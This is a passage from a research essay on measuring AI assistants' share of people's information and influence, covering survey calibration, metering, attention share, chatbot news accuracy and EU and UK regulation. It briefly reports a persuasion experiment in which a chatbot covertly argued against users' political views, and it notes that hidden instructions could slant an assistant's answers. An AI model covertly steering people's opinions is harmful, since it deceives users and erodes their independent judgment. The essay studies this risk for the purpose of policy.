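|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Who uses assistants, on any device | Exact frequency, AI text that people don't notice | Too low for occasional use |
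| Diary or phone prompts | AI alongside every other source | Skipped entries, AI text that people don't notice | Too low |
| Metered panel | Web visits and searches, with times | Phone apps, devices without the meter | Too low for assistants |
| Provider log | Messages to one company | Rival assistants, all other sources | Too high if every message counts as an occasion |
| Donated chats | Full questions and answers | Deleted chats, people who refuse | Too high for use per person |
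| Referral counts | Clicks from assistants | Answers that nobody clicks away from | Far too low |
| Bot requests | Pages that assistants fetch | Answers from memory | Either way |
| Declared user numbers | People who used a service at least once | How often, and for what | Too high as a guide to information |
| AI-text detector | Share of pages with AI text | Whether anyone reads them | Probably too high as a share of reading |

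It is better to use each instrument for the part it measures best, and to compare instruments where they measure the same thing. Averaging all the figures would be a mistake because their errors differ so much in size. Referral counts, for example, miss nearly all use of assistants, so averaging them with a survey result would only make that result less accurate.

An estimate of occasion share needs a diary, because only a diary also covers a person's other sources. Diaries have errors too. In *Inaccuracy and convergent validity*, 137 Czech adolescents usually reported less screen time and fewer phone checks than their phones had logged, even when they answered at the end of each day.

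### Correcting a survey with records

Calibration uses exact records from a few hundred people to correct the answers of several thousand. Researchers ask everyone in a large survey how often they look things up with an AI assistant, then record the actual use of some of them. For each answer, they calculate the average number of look-ups a day among the recorded people who gave it. They multiply that average by the proportion of the whole survey that gave the answer, and add up the results. The numbers below are invented.

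| Survey answer | Share of the large survey | Share of the metered group | Recorded look-ups a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Weekly | 15% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Less often | 20% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Never | 50% | 25% | 0.02 |

The metered people average 0.98 look-ups a day, which is too high for the country because in this example keen users are more willing to install a meter. Applying the metered people's recorded averages to the mix of answers in the large survey gives 0.54. This estimate uses the survey to correct for who agreed to be metered and the records to correct for what people misremember.

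The method assumes that people who accept the meter behave like people who gave the same answer but refused the meter. Nobody can check this assumption directly. Splitting each group further, by age or by how much people worry about privacy, makes the assumption more plausible, but the groups soon become too small.

Enlarging the survey adds little precision, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the metered group. If the number of look-ups has a standard deviation of 3 among daily users, metering 150 of those users gives their average to within about 0.5 either way. Heavy users affect the estimate most. When Sehgal and colleagues left out the 21 of their 408 workers who had most often used ChatGPT on paid studies, the rate of AI-assisted submissions fell from 1.00% to 0.40%. A calibration study should therefore meter more heavy users than their share of the population would call for,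 and weight them down afterwards.

The correction also has to match exactly what the survey asked. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' answers with their donated histories. About 60% of answers on time spent were correct to within 25%, and almost all the rest were too high. On how often people used TikTok, 74% of answers were correct, and about two-thirds of the rest were too low. Wenz et al. (2024), in *Measuring smartphone use*, found that Germans considerably overstated how much they used their phones but were more accurate about how many different things they did with them.

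For AI, this probably means a separate correction for each kind of use. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 people which of eight roles, such as making a decision or setting out options, ChatGPT or Claude most often played for them in personal matters. Only 12 named the role that a classifier found most often in their chat histories. Some of the others may have interpreted the role descriptions differently from how the classifier applied them, as the researchers acknowledge. Even so, a correction worked out for recipes shouldn't be applied to questions about relationships or news.

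Corrections to survey figures also go out of date. Konitzer, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Estimates of News Consumption from Survey and Passively Collected Behavioral Data*, compared surveys by Pew and Gallup with Nielsen and Comscore records. In the records, the share of Facebook users who got news there fell from 38% in 2016 to 28% in 2018, after Facebook changed its feed to favour posts from friends and family, but Pew's survey figure did not change. Applying the 2016 correction to the 2018 survey would have missed the fall.

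All of this treats the meter as the truth, but Jürgens, Stark and Magin (2020) showed in *Two Half-Truths Make a Whole?* that phone tracking data have distortions of their own. Cernat, Keusch and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating measurement quality in digital trace data and surveys*, used a technique that does not assume either source is right. They measured five behaviours, including calls, photos and browsing, with both a survey and a phone meter. If a person's survey answers are high for all five behaviours and the meter's figures are not, the excess probably comes from how that person answers surveys. The technique estimates each source's error from how closely the measurements agree across behaviours and methods.

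### Estimating one number from above and below

A second technique estimates the same number in two independent ways. Researchers divide a company's total by the population, and separately take the average in a panel and correct it for what the panel misses.

Konitzer and colleagues did this for Facebook in 2018. The company reported 242 million monthly users in the United States and Canada, which have 297 million people old enough for an account, or 81%. Metered panels gave 83% for Americans. Pew's survey gave 68%. With only the survey and the panels, it would have been hard to tell which was wrong, but the company's total points clearly to the survey. (Some Facebook accounts are fake, so the company's figure is a little too high.)

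When two estimates of the same quantity differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the gap. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.7 look-ups a day, for example, at least one is off by 0.05 or more.

A small gap is weaker evidence, because both estimates can share an error. OpenAI leaves company accounts out of its usage data, and some household panels leave out employers' computers, so comparing the two would not show how much people look up at work. The two estimates may also count different things. Pew Research Center's *The promise and pitfalls of using passive data* (2020) found that web traffic gave higher estimates of online news use than either a survey or a metered panel. One likely reason is that traffic data can count the same person once per device.

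### Bounds where data are missing

When no source fills a gap, it is best to calculate the lowest and highest values the data allow. Suppose a panel has 1,000 members and the meter records 250 of them using an assistant in a given week. Another 450 have no recorded use and a meter on every device. The remaining 300 have no recorded use but own a phone without the meter. Reach is 25% if none of those 300 used an assistant on the phone and 55% if all of them did.

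Another source can narrow that range, but a bigger panel would not. If 180 of the 300 say in a survey that they have no assistant on their phone, the upper bound falls to 37%, though that figure is only as reliable as their answers. Bounds can still show a trend. If the lower bound three years later is 40%, reach has risen, whatever people were doing on the phones without meters.

Konitzer and colleagues tested survey results against an upper bound. Their panel showed who followed links from social media to news stories, but only on computers. For phones, they knew just how many people used Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. They assumed that phone users followed news links at the same rate as computer users, and that nobody used more than one of the three services, which makes the total as large as possible. By this estimate, at most 9% of American adults followed news links on five or more days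 in a month, and at most 23% on two or more. In a Gallup survey, 41% said they got news this way a fair amount, and in a Pew survey, 47% said they did so at least sometimes.

The survey figures are almost certainly too high, though the test is less strict than it looks. Gallup's question covered seeing links as well as reading them, and scrolling past a headline leaves no click. The assumption about phones seems reasonable for news links but would be a bad one for AI, since people use apps far more for assistants than for search engines.

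### A worked national estimate

The three techniques fit together in one calculation. Take a country with 50 million adults. Every input below is invented.

| Step | Calculation | Occasions per adult per day |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants, from above | 140 million adult messages × 25% seeking information ÷ 50 million | 0.70 |
| Assistants, from below | 0.3 look-ups on the web, doubled for apps | 0.60 |
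| Assistants, value used | Midpoint of the two | 0.65 |
| AI summaries | 4 searches × 30% with a summary × 60% of those read | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.65 + 0.72 | 1.37 |

If the average adult gets information on 15 occasions a day from all sources, AI's share is 1.37 ÷ 15, or 9%.

Nobody knows precisely how many summaries people read, so bounds are useful. If people read every summary that appeared, the AI total would be 0.65 + 1.2 = 1.85 occasions and the share would be 12%. If they read none, the share would be 4%. The share also depends on what the researcher divides by. If the researcher counts only look-ups with assistants and search engines, the share is 1.37 ÷ 4.65, or 29%, which is a correct figure for the narrower question of how people look things up.

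The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest as they were.

| Input | Range tried | AI's share of all occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions a day from all sources | 10 to 25 | 14% to 5% |
| Assistant look-ups a day | 0.3 to 1.4 | 7% to 14% |
| Searches that show a summary | 20% to 40% | 8% to 11% |
| Summaries that people read | 40% to 80% | 8% to 11% |
| Searches a day | 3 to 5 | 8% to 10% |

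The total number of occasions on which people get information from any source has the largest effect on the estimate and the least data behind it. Only a diary study can supply this number, and the count depends on whether it includes a glance at a road sign or a remark from a colleague. It would help if researchers published AI's share of look-ups alongside its share of all occasions, since the look-up figure doesn't depend on this input.

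Assistant look-ups come second, even though the two estimates were only 0.1 apart, because that closeness is partly luck. The low end of the range, 0.3, is the panel's figure with no allowance for apps. The high end, 1.4, is the company's figure if half of all messages count as information instead of a quarter. Practical guidance and information seeking together make up about half of ChatGPT messages. The doubling for apps is also a guess. If people make 70% of their look-ups in apps, the right multiplier is 3.3 and the panel-based estimate rises to 1.0.

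A single look-up can also take several messages. If it typically takes two, the estimate from above drops to 0.35, and the two estimates no longer agree at all. A real study would need to define a look-up before comparing them.

The calculation leaves out agents' reports and AI-written pages. Suppose that 3 of the 15 daily occasions are visits to web pages and that AI wrote 10% of the pages people open. That adds 0.3 occasions and raises the share from 9% to 11%. If one adult in 20 gets one report a day from an agent, the share rises by only another third of a percentage point, though agent use is the input most likely to grow.

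Most of the real inputs exist in some form, but the 140 million figure is the hardest to find. The 2025 study of ChatGPT use put the worldwide total at about 18 billion messages a week, but OpenAI's regular data releases give each topic's share of messages and no national totals.

### A yearly study

A study designed for this purpose would use as many instruments as possible on the same group of people. It would start with a probability panel that answers the same questionnaire every year. Some members would also install a meter, some would answer phone prompts for a week, and those who use an AI assistant could donate their chats.

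The number of people needed depends on how small a change the study has to detect. To tell a reach of *p₁* from a reach of *p₂* a year later, each wave needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 10% to 13%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 people per wave. If weighting increases the variance by half, the study needs about 2,650. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take about 14,700 people per wave before any allowance for weighting.

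A sample of 2,650 is easily achievable. *Baseline Exposure to Common Data Visualization Types Among the U.S. Adult Population* (2026) used AmeriSpeak, an American probability panel of more than 54,000 people. The panel runs a shared survey of about 1,000 adults every two weeks, so three rounds would be enough. In the British panel that *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) describes, an average of 50% of invited members answered each survey, so 2,650 answers would take about 5,300 invitations. At that panel's lowest response rate, 32%, they would take about 8,300.

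Asking the same people every year would make changes easier to detect, because differences between individuals would no longer affect the comparison. If people's answers in the two years have a correlation of 0.5, the required sample falls from 1,770 to about 890. But panels lose members, so a study would need to keep some people and add new ones each year.

#### The meter and the prompts

Ramirez and colleagues report that GESIS, the institute behind GESIS Surf, has already run the metered part with members of its survey panel for more than two years. About half of the panel's sample was selected at random, according to GESIS's *Call for Research Proposals*. The panel has also carried a module on awareness and use of AI, listed in GESIS's *Study Descriptions*, so GESIS already has both survey answers about AI and browsing records from this panel.

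GESIS pays participants €5 for installing the meter and €5 for each month with at least 15 active days, or €65 for a full first year. Paying 500 people for that year would cost €32,500, far less than employing the staff who maintain the software.

GESIS's records leave out phones and contain a copy of the page for only 49.9% of visits, partly because the meter restricts what it collects from a list of around 30,000 sensitive sites. But the collection rules work site by site, so a study of AI could ask participants to agree to full copies of search results and assistant conversations while email and banking stay blocked.

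Persuading survey respondents to share their browsing data is hard. GESIS's *Digitale Verhaltensdaten im ALLBUS* announced browsing data linked to Germany's general social survey, but only 104 respondents had taken part. That is enough to test the method, but a calibration that splits them by survey answer, age and kind of use would have too few people in each group.

The phone prompts would supply the total number of occasions. If AI's share of each person's occasions has a standard deviation of 15 points, then 500 people would give the average share to within about 1.3 points. Taking part may change people's behaviour. Konitzer and colleagues warn that people who expect questions about politics may start reading more political news. Researchers can measure this effect by leaving a random part of the panel without the meter or the prompts and comparing the two groups' answers in the next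 yearly survey.

#### Donated chats

If half of the 2,650 respondents use chatbots, as in the United States, about 1,300 could donate their histories. Slides titled *What do people do online?* put participation in donation studies between 12% and 37% of those surveyed, which would yield roughly 160 to 480 histories. The donors would not be typical. *Opting in but not Donating?*, a study that asked for Google Search histories during Germany's 2025 election, found that younger people and voters for the Green Party and the liberal FDP were more likely to donate. Search histories would still be worth requesting because they include phone searches made while logged in.

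Asking people again each year is a bigger difficulty. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* reports on 2,318 Germans who were asked twice, about six months apart, to donate their TikTok, YouTube, Facebook or Instagram data. The first time, 297 (12.8%) donated. Half of the sample took part in the second wave, and 14.0% of those participants donated, but 68% of the original donors did not donate again. Facebook also changed its file format during the second wave, which broke the researchers' software and caused the loss of an unknown number of donations.

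Instagram gave users only seven days of viewing history and TikTok about three months, but a ChatGPT export contains every conversation the user has kept. One donation can therefore cover several years, and a study could recruit new donors each time instead of going back to earlier ones.

Some people might agree to share less. Cheng and colleagues built a website that sorted each person's chats into categories using Google's Gemini, showed them the results and produced a file with labels and dates but no text. Participants could read the file before sending it, and the researchers never stored the conversations. Of the 139 people who qualified, 52 finished. Without the text, nobody can relabel the chats if the categories turn out to be wrong, so it would make sense to offer this version only to people who refuse the full one.

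#### What linking has achieved so far

At least one project has combined all of these sources. It ran in Germany in 2021 and used several surveys, a meter and data donation among 2,100 members of an opt-in panel (Keusch, 2024). The project studied the quality of the measurements, and one of its results was Cernat and colleagues' method of judging surveys and meters together.

Linking has also shown that surveys are useful for some purposes. Conference notes on snurb.info, a media researcher's blog, describe a study of nearly 700 Germans that compared repeated surveys with web browsing records. The two were strongly correlated for mainstream political information. If that holds for assistants, a yearly survey could track the trend, and the more expensive instruments could establish the level.

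The market research company MFour may have the closest thing to the full design for AI. It says it can link the ChatGPT conversations that its panel members share to the same people's app use, browsing and survey answers. Its panel consists of volunteers and its customers want to know what people buy, so its data can't replace a public study. But the data cover phone apps, which a browser meter like GESIS's leaves out.

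## From share of use to influence over what people know

A yearly study would show how much of people's information comes through AI. But regulators usually care more about influence, meaning how much an assistant could change what people believe or how they vote. Two sources with equal shares can differ greatly in influence if one reaches people who get their information nowhere else, or is wrong more often.

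### Averaging over people

Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, proposed attention share as a way to judge the political power of media companies. A company's attention share is the fraction of each person's attention that goes to it, averaged over people.

| Person | Minutes of news | Minutes from the assistant | Assistant's part of that person's news |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 100% |
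| Second | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Third | 90 | 0 | 0% |

The assistant has 20 of the 200 minutes, so its time share is 10%. Its attention share is (100% + 10% + 0%) ÷ 3, or 37%. With survey weights, the formula is

attention share = Σ (wᵢ × aᵢ ÷ nᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

where aᵢ is now the person's minutes from the assistant and nᵢ is their minutes from all sources.

The gap between 10% and 37% comes almost entirely from the first person, who follows little news and gets all of it from the assistant. If the assistant gives a slanted account of a strike, the second person could notice the slant during their 90 minutes of news from other sources, but the first person has no other sources. A share of total time gives the first person very little weight, although their vote counts as much as anyone else's.

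Prat makes the same point with a television example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*. In his invented country, two channels each have 10 million viewers who watch for an hour a week. The first channel is its viewers' only source of news, while the second channel's viewers also read newspapers or websites. The channels have identical ratings, but the first has an attention share of 50% and the second has 18.75%.

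### From attention to votes

Prat (2018), in *Media Power*, defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if reporting were unbiased. Suppose candidate B would get a share *s* of the vote after fair coverage, and a source with attention share *a* starts campaigning for B's opponent. In the worst case the source wins over a fraction *a* of all voters, which leaves B with (1 − *a*) × *s*. That is a tie when it equals one half, so the source can wipe out a lead of up to

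power = *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

For the assistant in the example, this is 0.37 ÷ 0.63, or a lead of 58 percentage points. Using the 10% time share instead would give 11 points.

In the worst case, every voter is naive, meaning that they take what they read at face value. If only a fraction *ν* of voters are naive, *νa* replaces *a* in the formula. If 10% are naive, the assistant's power falls from 58 points to about 4.

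Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, applied the method to a Reuters Institute survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. In the United States, Facebook reached 52% of respondents and the Murdoch family's News Corp reached 46%. But Facebook's attention share was only 5.8%, against 10.4% for News Corp, because Facebook's users tended to have more other sources. The BBC had the largest attention share in Britain, at 25%, and Kennedy and Prat calculate that about 8% of British voters would have to be naive for the BBC to move one point of the vote. They consider a review of persuasion research that found success rates between 6% and 20%, so 8% is plausible.

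Assistants probably resemble Facebook more than News Corp, at least for news. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) found that 21% of British adults use AI tools for news. Only 5% rely solely on online intermediaries, which in Ofcom's definition include AI tools, and 2% rely solely on social media, so at most 3% get news only from AI. If the other 18% each have at least one other source, and people divide their attention equally among sources, AI's share of attention can't exceed 3% + 18% ÷ 2, or 12%. If AI users typically had four other sources, its share would be about 4%.

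That covers everyone in Britain and treats all AI tools as one source. It would be a mistake to apply it to health or legal questions, where many people may ask only an assistant.

### What the method assumes

Equal division is the weakest of these assumptions. The Reuters Institute survey asked which sources people had used in the past week but not for how long, so Kennedy and Prat gave each source the same weight. If someone watches the evening news every day and once glanced at a chatbot's answer, the chatbot gets half the weight. Prat also assumes that a minute with one source conveys as much as a minute with another, and says nobody has the evidence to settle whether that is true.

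The result also depends heavily on how many sources people tick. Kennedy and Prat checked their British figures, which came from an online survey, against a face-to-face Ofcom survey. The BBC's reach was almost the same in both, at 79% and 80%, but its power was 0.34 in the online survey and 0.65 in Ofcom's. Those power figures correspond to attention shares of 25% and 39%. Online respondents reported more sources, and every extra source lowers the share of the others. A questionnaire with a longer list of websites could therefore make an AI company look less powerful even if people's habits stayed the same.

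Two economists commented on the paper when it appeared. Roberto Galbiati pointed out that the national samples weren't large and that an online survey over-represents internet users. David Hémous tested whether the paper's measures of concentration and information inequality predicted voter turnout in 35 countries, and found no relationship. This isn't a strong objection, because turnout depends on so much else, but nobody has shown that a country's attention shares have political consequences. Hémous also noted that the paper's measures don't show whether people hear both sides. The figures can be the same in a country where each half of the population follows one left-leaning and one right-leaning outlet as in a country where each half hears only its own side.

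The power formula is also harder to apply to assistants because it describes an owner who pushes the whole audience the same way. A newspaper owner can do that with one front page, but an assistant writes a different answer for each person, so its slant would have to be consistent across millions of separate conversations. Training or a hidden instruction could make it consistent, but the formula assumes that it already is.

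### Who gets credit for a BBC report

Ofcom's share of references counts the news sources people say they use, weights each mention by how often they use the source, and calculates each source's share of the total. British authorities have used these shares when reviewing media mergers.

These figures are not attention shares, although Prat's essay treats them as such. Ofcom adds up everyone's references before dividing, so a person with ten sources counts ten times as much as a person with one. Suppose three people use one, ten and nine sources every day, and the first two include the assistant. The assistant then has 2 of 20 references, or 10%, but its attention share is 37%, as in the example with minutes.

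The LSE Media Policy Project (2015) criticised share of references for relying on memory when companies such as Comscore already record what people do online. This objection is weaker for AI because those records miss most use of phone apps. A more serious problem is deciding what a reference refers to. Labo warned in *Response to Ofcom Media plurality measurement framework* that the figures would be misleading unless surveys separated news providers from gatekeepers and "conduits".

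Suppose someone asks ChatGPT what happened in parliament and it summarises a BBC report. The reference could go to ChatGPT, to the BBC or to both. Ofcom has faced a similar question with commercial radio, where stations broadcast bulletins that Sky News Radio produces. It separates the retail level (the brand people hear) from the wholesale level (the organisation that produces the news). RadioCentre, which represents the stations, objected that the stations make editorial decisions too, and Ofcom agreed to consider editorial role as well as production.

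More recently, Ofcom has leaned towards crediting news to its producer. Its 2026 report uses "source" for organisations that create news stories, wherever people come across them. Counting what people see on social media and video sites in this way raises the BBC's reach from 77% to 80%, and from 66% to 73% among 16- to 24-year-olds. Kennedy and Prat, by contrast, count services such as Google News as sources in their own right, because their owners could change the algorithms to favour certain stories.

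The choice of rule can determine whether a regulator sees any change. In an invented country, the BBC gets 40 of every 100 references, two newspapers get 20 each, and an assistant gets 20. The assistant takes half its news from the BBC and a quarter from each newspaper. Some years later the assistant gets 60 of every 100 references, and each of the others gets half as many as before. The table shows the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one source has a 100% share.

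| Who gets the reference when the assistant answers | Assistant gets 20 of 100 | Assistant gets 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 2,800 | 4,200 |
| The publisher it drew on | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| Both, in full | 2,882 | 2,871 |

Crediting the assistant raises measured concentration by half, while crediting the publishers leaves it unchanged, even though one company now chooses the wording of 60% of the country's news. Crediting both keeps the index almost flat, because the extra references to the assistant increase the total by which every share is divided.

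Ofcom dropped this index from its framework in 2015 and now looks at the shares directly. Kennedy and Prat are also wary of the index. In all but one of their 36 countries it stayed below 1,500, the level at which American competition authorities would call a market moderately concentrated, even though several had a broadcaster that could plausibly swing an election. But looking at the shares directly doesn't solve the problem of attribution.

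It seems best to publish two sets of shares, one based on who words the news and one based on who reports it. Ofcom's framework already separates retail from wholesale, so this would need no new principle. The first set is easy to produce from a survey, but the second requires knowing where the assistant's answers came from, which users can't be expected to know.

Assistants do not draw on publishers in anything like proportion to their popularity. IPPR, a British think tank, put news questions to four AI tools. According to IPPR's *Revealed*, ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the Daily Mail in none. The BBC did not appear in answers from ChatGPT or Gemini. If the assistant in the example took all its news from one newspaper, that paper would have 70 of the 100 references in the later period and the index would be 5,400.

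Citations are also incomplete evidence of where an assistant's information came from. As the research on donated histories showed, assistants often make claims that match a page they found but didn't cite. A newspaper that an assistant cites may also have been following up a BBC story.

### How often the answers are wrong

A share of use counts wrong answers the same as right ones. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how often chatbots get recent news right. For two weeks in February 2026, they took each day's stories from six BBC services in different languages, generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in them, and asked six chatbots the questions with web search on.

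The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, GPT-5 got 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%. So with an equal share of people's news questions, GPT-4o mini would give about seven times as many wrong answers as Gemini 3 Flash. Companies have since released newer models, so these scores are probably out of date, but differences between models are likely to persist.

Multiple-choice tests overstate how well chatbots perform because the right answer is among the options. When the researchers repeated one day's questions without the options, scores fell by 11% to 13% for the best systems and by 16% to 17% on average across all six. Scores fell much further when the researchers added a false detail to the question, as someone who half remembers a story might. Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% then scored between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable accepted the false detail 64% of the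 time.

Accuracy also differed by language. The chatbots got 79% of the Hindi questions right, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Their Hindi was fluent, and most of their errors came from finding the wrong source. A national share for India would not show that Hindi speakers get worse information from the same assistant.

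In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the report, journalists from 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

The broadcasters' 45% is consistent with Suzgun and colleagues' 4% to 31%. The broadcasters asked older models open questions and also marked answers down for missing or misleading sources, whereas the multiple-choice test scored only whether the chatbot picked the right option. Public broadcasters have an interest in showing that assistants mishandle their journalism, but their journalists are also well placed to spot when that happens. For a regulator, 20% is a better figure than 45% to set beside a share of use,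 since a correct answer with a poor citation still informs the reader correctly.

Neither study shows what people went on to believe. Someone who also watches the evening news will probably not believe an error about a minister's resignation for long. Someone with no other source, like the first person in Prat's kind of example, may keep believing it, so accuracy matters most where attention share is furthest above time share.

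### How persuasive AI is

Ofcom tries to measure a source's influence by asking people how important it is to them, whether they trust it and whether it helps them make up their minds. In its 2026 survey, people rated AI services second-lowest for trustworthiness, accuracy and impartiality, above only social media and video sites. Experiments are better evidence of influence than these ratings, because people are unlikely to be fully aware of how the media affects them, as Ofcom acknowledged in 2015. The low ratings therefore may not mean that AI has less influence than its share of use suggests.

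Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. So a minute with an AI that is trying to persuade can have more effect on an attentive person than a minute with a skilled human.

Most conversations with assistants aren't like that. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested something closer to what regulators fear. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

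Given these numbers, a small share of use can move public opinion more than a large one. Suppose 40% of voters use an assistant that covertly pushes one policy, and it moves them by 1 point on average. Opinion in the whole electorate moves by 0.4 points. If instead only 5% of voters have one open conversation about the policy, and each moves by 21 points, the electorate moves by about 1 point, more than twice as much.

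The calculation probably overstates the effect of the open conversation. People in an experiment have agreed to take part, whereas in ordinary life few would sit through an argument against their own views, and the effect may fade. The covert result is also limited to one policy that came up only occasionally. A slant on a subject that people ask about every day, or know little about, could have a larger effect.

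Accuracy and persuasiveness also interact. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), cited by Suzgun and colleagues, found that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, and that methods that make it more persuasive make it less accurate. A regulator therefore can't simply multiply share of use by separate scores for accuracy and persuasiveness.

### Share as a limit on influence

Prat's work gives regulators a good reason to collect attention shares for newspapers and broadcasters, because a source's share puts an upper limit on its power. A newspaper with 2% of people's attention can close a gap of at most about two points between candidates, even if every voter is naive, so nobody needs to worry much about its slant. A large share doesn't prove that a source has influence, since its audience may discount what it says.

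The ceiling is less reliable for AI because it assumes that a source's effect on a person is no greater than its share of that person's attention. For someone who follows the news for five hours a week, a ten-minute conversation is about 3% of their news time, but in the experiment one conversation shifted opinion by 21 points. A low attention share is therefore reassuring only as long as assistants aren't trying to persuade people.

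AI's effect on people's knowledge, as opposed to their opinions, depends on what they would have learned without it. The UK AI Security Institute study of British voters, mentioned earlier, found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. If that holds more widely, AI's share of look-ups could double with little effect on how much people know. The shift could still change whose reporting they learn from, and whether they all make the same mistakes when the assistant is wrong.

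## What regulators could monitor, and under which laws

Most regulatory decisions depend on one number, and sometimes a rough one is enough. Few require a full estimate of the share of people's information that reaches them through AI.

| Decision | Number needed | Precision needed | Best source today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the EU treats a service as very large | People who use it in a month | Rough, unless the service is near the threshold | The company's declaration |
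| Whether a country has enough independent news sources | Attention share or share of references | A few percentage points | A large yearly survey |
| Whether a competition remedy works | Clicks to publishers with and without AI summaries | High, for each publisher | Google's records |
| Whether assistants mislead voters | Share of voters who ask, and how often the answers are wrong | A few points, but within days | A quick survey and test questions |
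| Whether a health agency should issue or correct a warning | Daily questions about the hazard, by country | Enough to notice a doubling | Provider logs, which aren't public |

### The EU's threshold of 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI declared that ChatGPT had passed this threshold, and the Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to elections, minors, public security and users' well-being.

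The designation rests on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million users (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The figure is an average for the six months to March 2026 (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). Since it is about three and a half times the threshold, the decision would have been the same even if OpenAI had mistakenly tripled the true number. But a 5% overcount would be enough to put a service that declared 47 million over the threshold. Such an error is easy to make, for example by counting someone twice because they use a phone and a laptop without logging in.

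The 159.1 million are users of ChatGPT's search function and only part of its audience, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and counts it as a search engine because it can respond to people's questions, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The Commission doesn't seem to have separated the search function from the rest of the product. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that OpenAI must also assess the risks of ordinary chat, as a system related to search, but they treat the question as open. In the donated histories described earlier, about 94% of ChatGPT's answers involved no web search, so duties limited to search would miss most of what people read on ChatGPT.

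### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act may be more useful than the user count. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers can request data from a designated service to study the systemic risks the Act lists, or to check whether the company is doing enough about them. Harm to media pluralism is one of those risks, so a study of how much of Europeans' news comes through ChatGPT ought to qualify.

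The researchers apply through a national regulator, most likely Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán in OpenAI's case, because the company's European business is based in Dublin. They could ask OpenAI for the news count suggested earlier, broken down by country. OpenAI might object that Article 40 gives access to data the company already holds and doesn't require it to produce new statistics. This objection has some merit, and nobody can test it before the duties start to apply in January 2027.

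Google has been subject to the same rules for longer. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. Another part of the article gives unvetted researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to a service's publicly accessible data. This is useful for studying social networks but much less so for assistants like ChatGPT, because conversations with them are private.

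### Audience measurement and the European Media Freedom Act

*Audience measurement*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, summarises the rules on audience figures in the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024). Companies that measure audiences with their own systems, as online platforms do, must explain their methods to media companies and advertisers, pay for an independent audit every year and hand over measurement data on request.

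Whether assistants fall under these rules depends on the definition of audience measurement. A 2023 draft by the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, defined it as processing data about people who use media services, or content on online platforms, for certain commercial decisions. ChatGPT fits this definition badly because the Commission classes it as a search engine, not a platform, and no editor is responsible for its answers as one is for a news bulletin. The strongest case for including it is probably an answer that reproduces part of a newspaper article, if OpenAI records how many people saw it and uses the figure to sell advertising. OpenAI is bringing advertising to ChatGPT across Europe. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on this.

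Broadcasters don't seem to have pressed for the rules to cover AI assistants. The EBU (2025) and its partners asked the Commission to read the rules broadly enough to cover telecoms operators, connected devices and operating systems as well as YouTube and Facebook, but their list doesn't name assistants. Even if the rules did apply to assistants, each media company would receive figures about its own content, and nobody would receive a total.

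### Plurality in the United Kingdom

British ministers can ask Ofcom to report on whether a media merger would leave too few independent voices. The process starts with a merger, so an assistant that grows by attracting users never triggers it. Ofcom can still measure the use of AI tools for news through its yearly news survey, which found that 21% of adults use them this way.

Ofcom changed that survey in 2025. It now asks about the past month instead of "nowadays", invites people to think of news more broadly, runs the survey all year and does 70% of adult interviews online, up from 60%. The changes capture more of the news that people come across by accident, but they also raised reported use on every platform, and Ofcom advises caution in comparing the results with earlier years. It is also exploring passive monitoring, in which software would record what people see.

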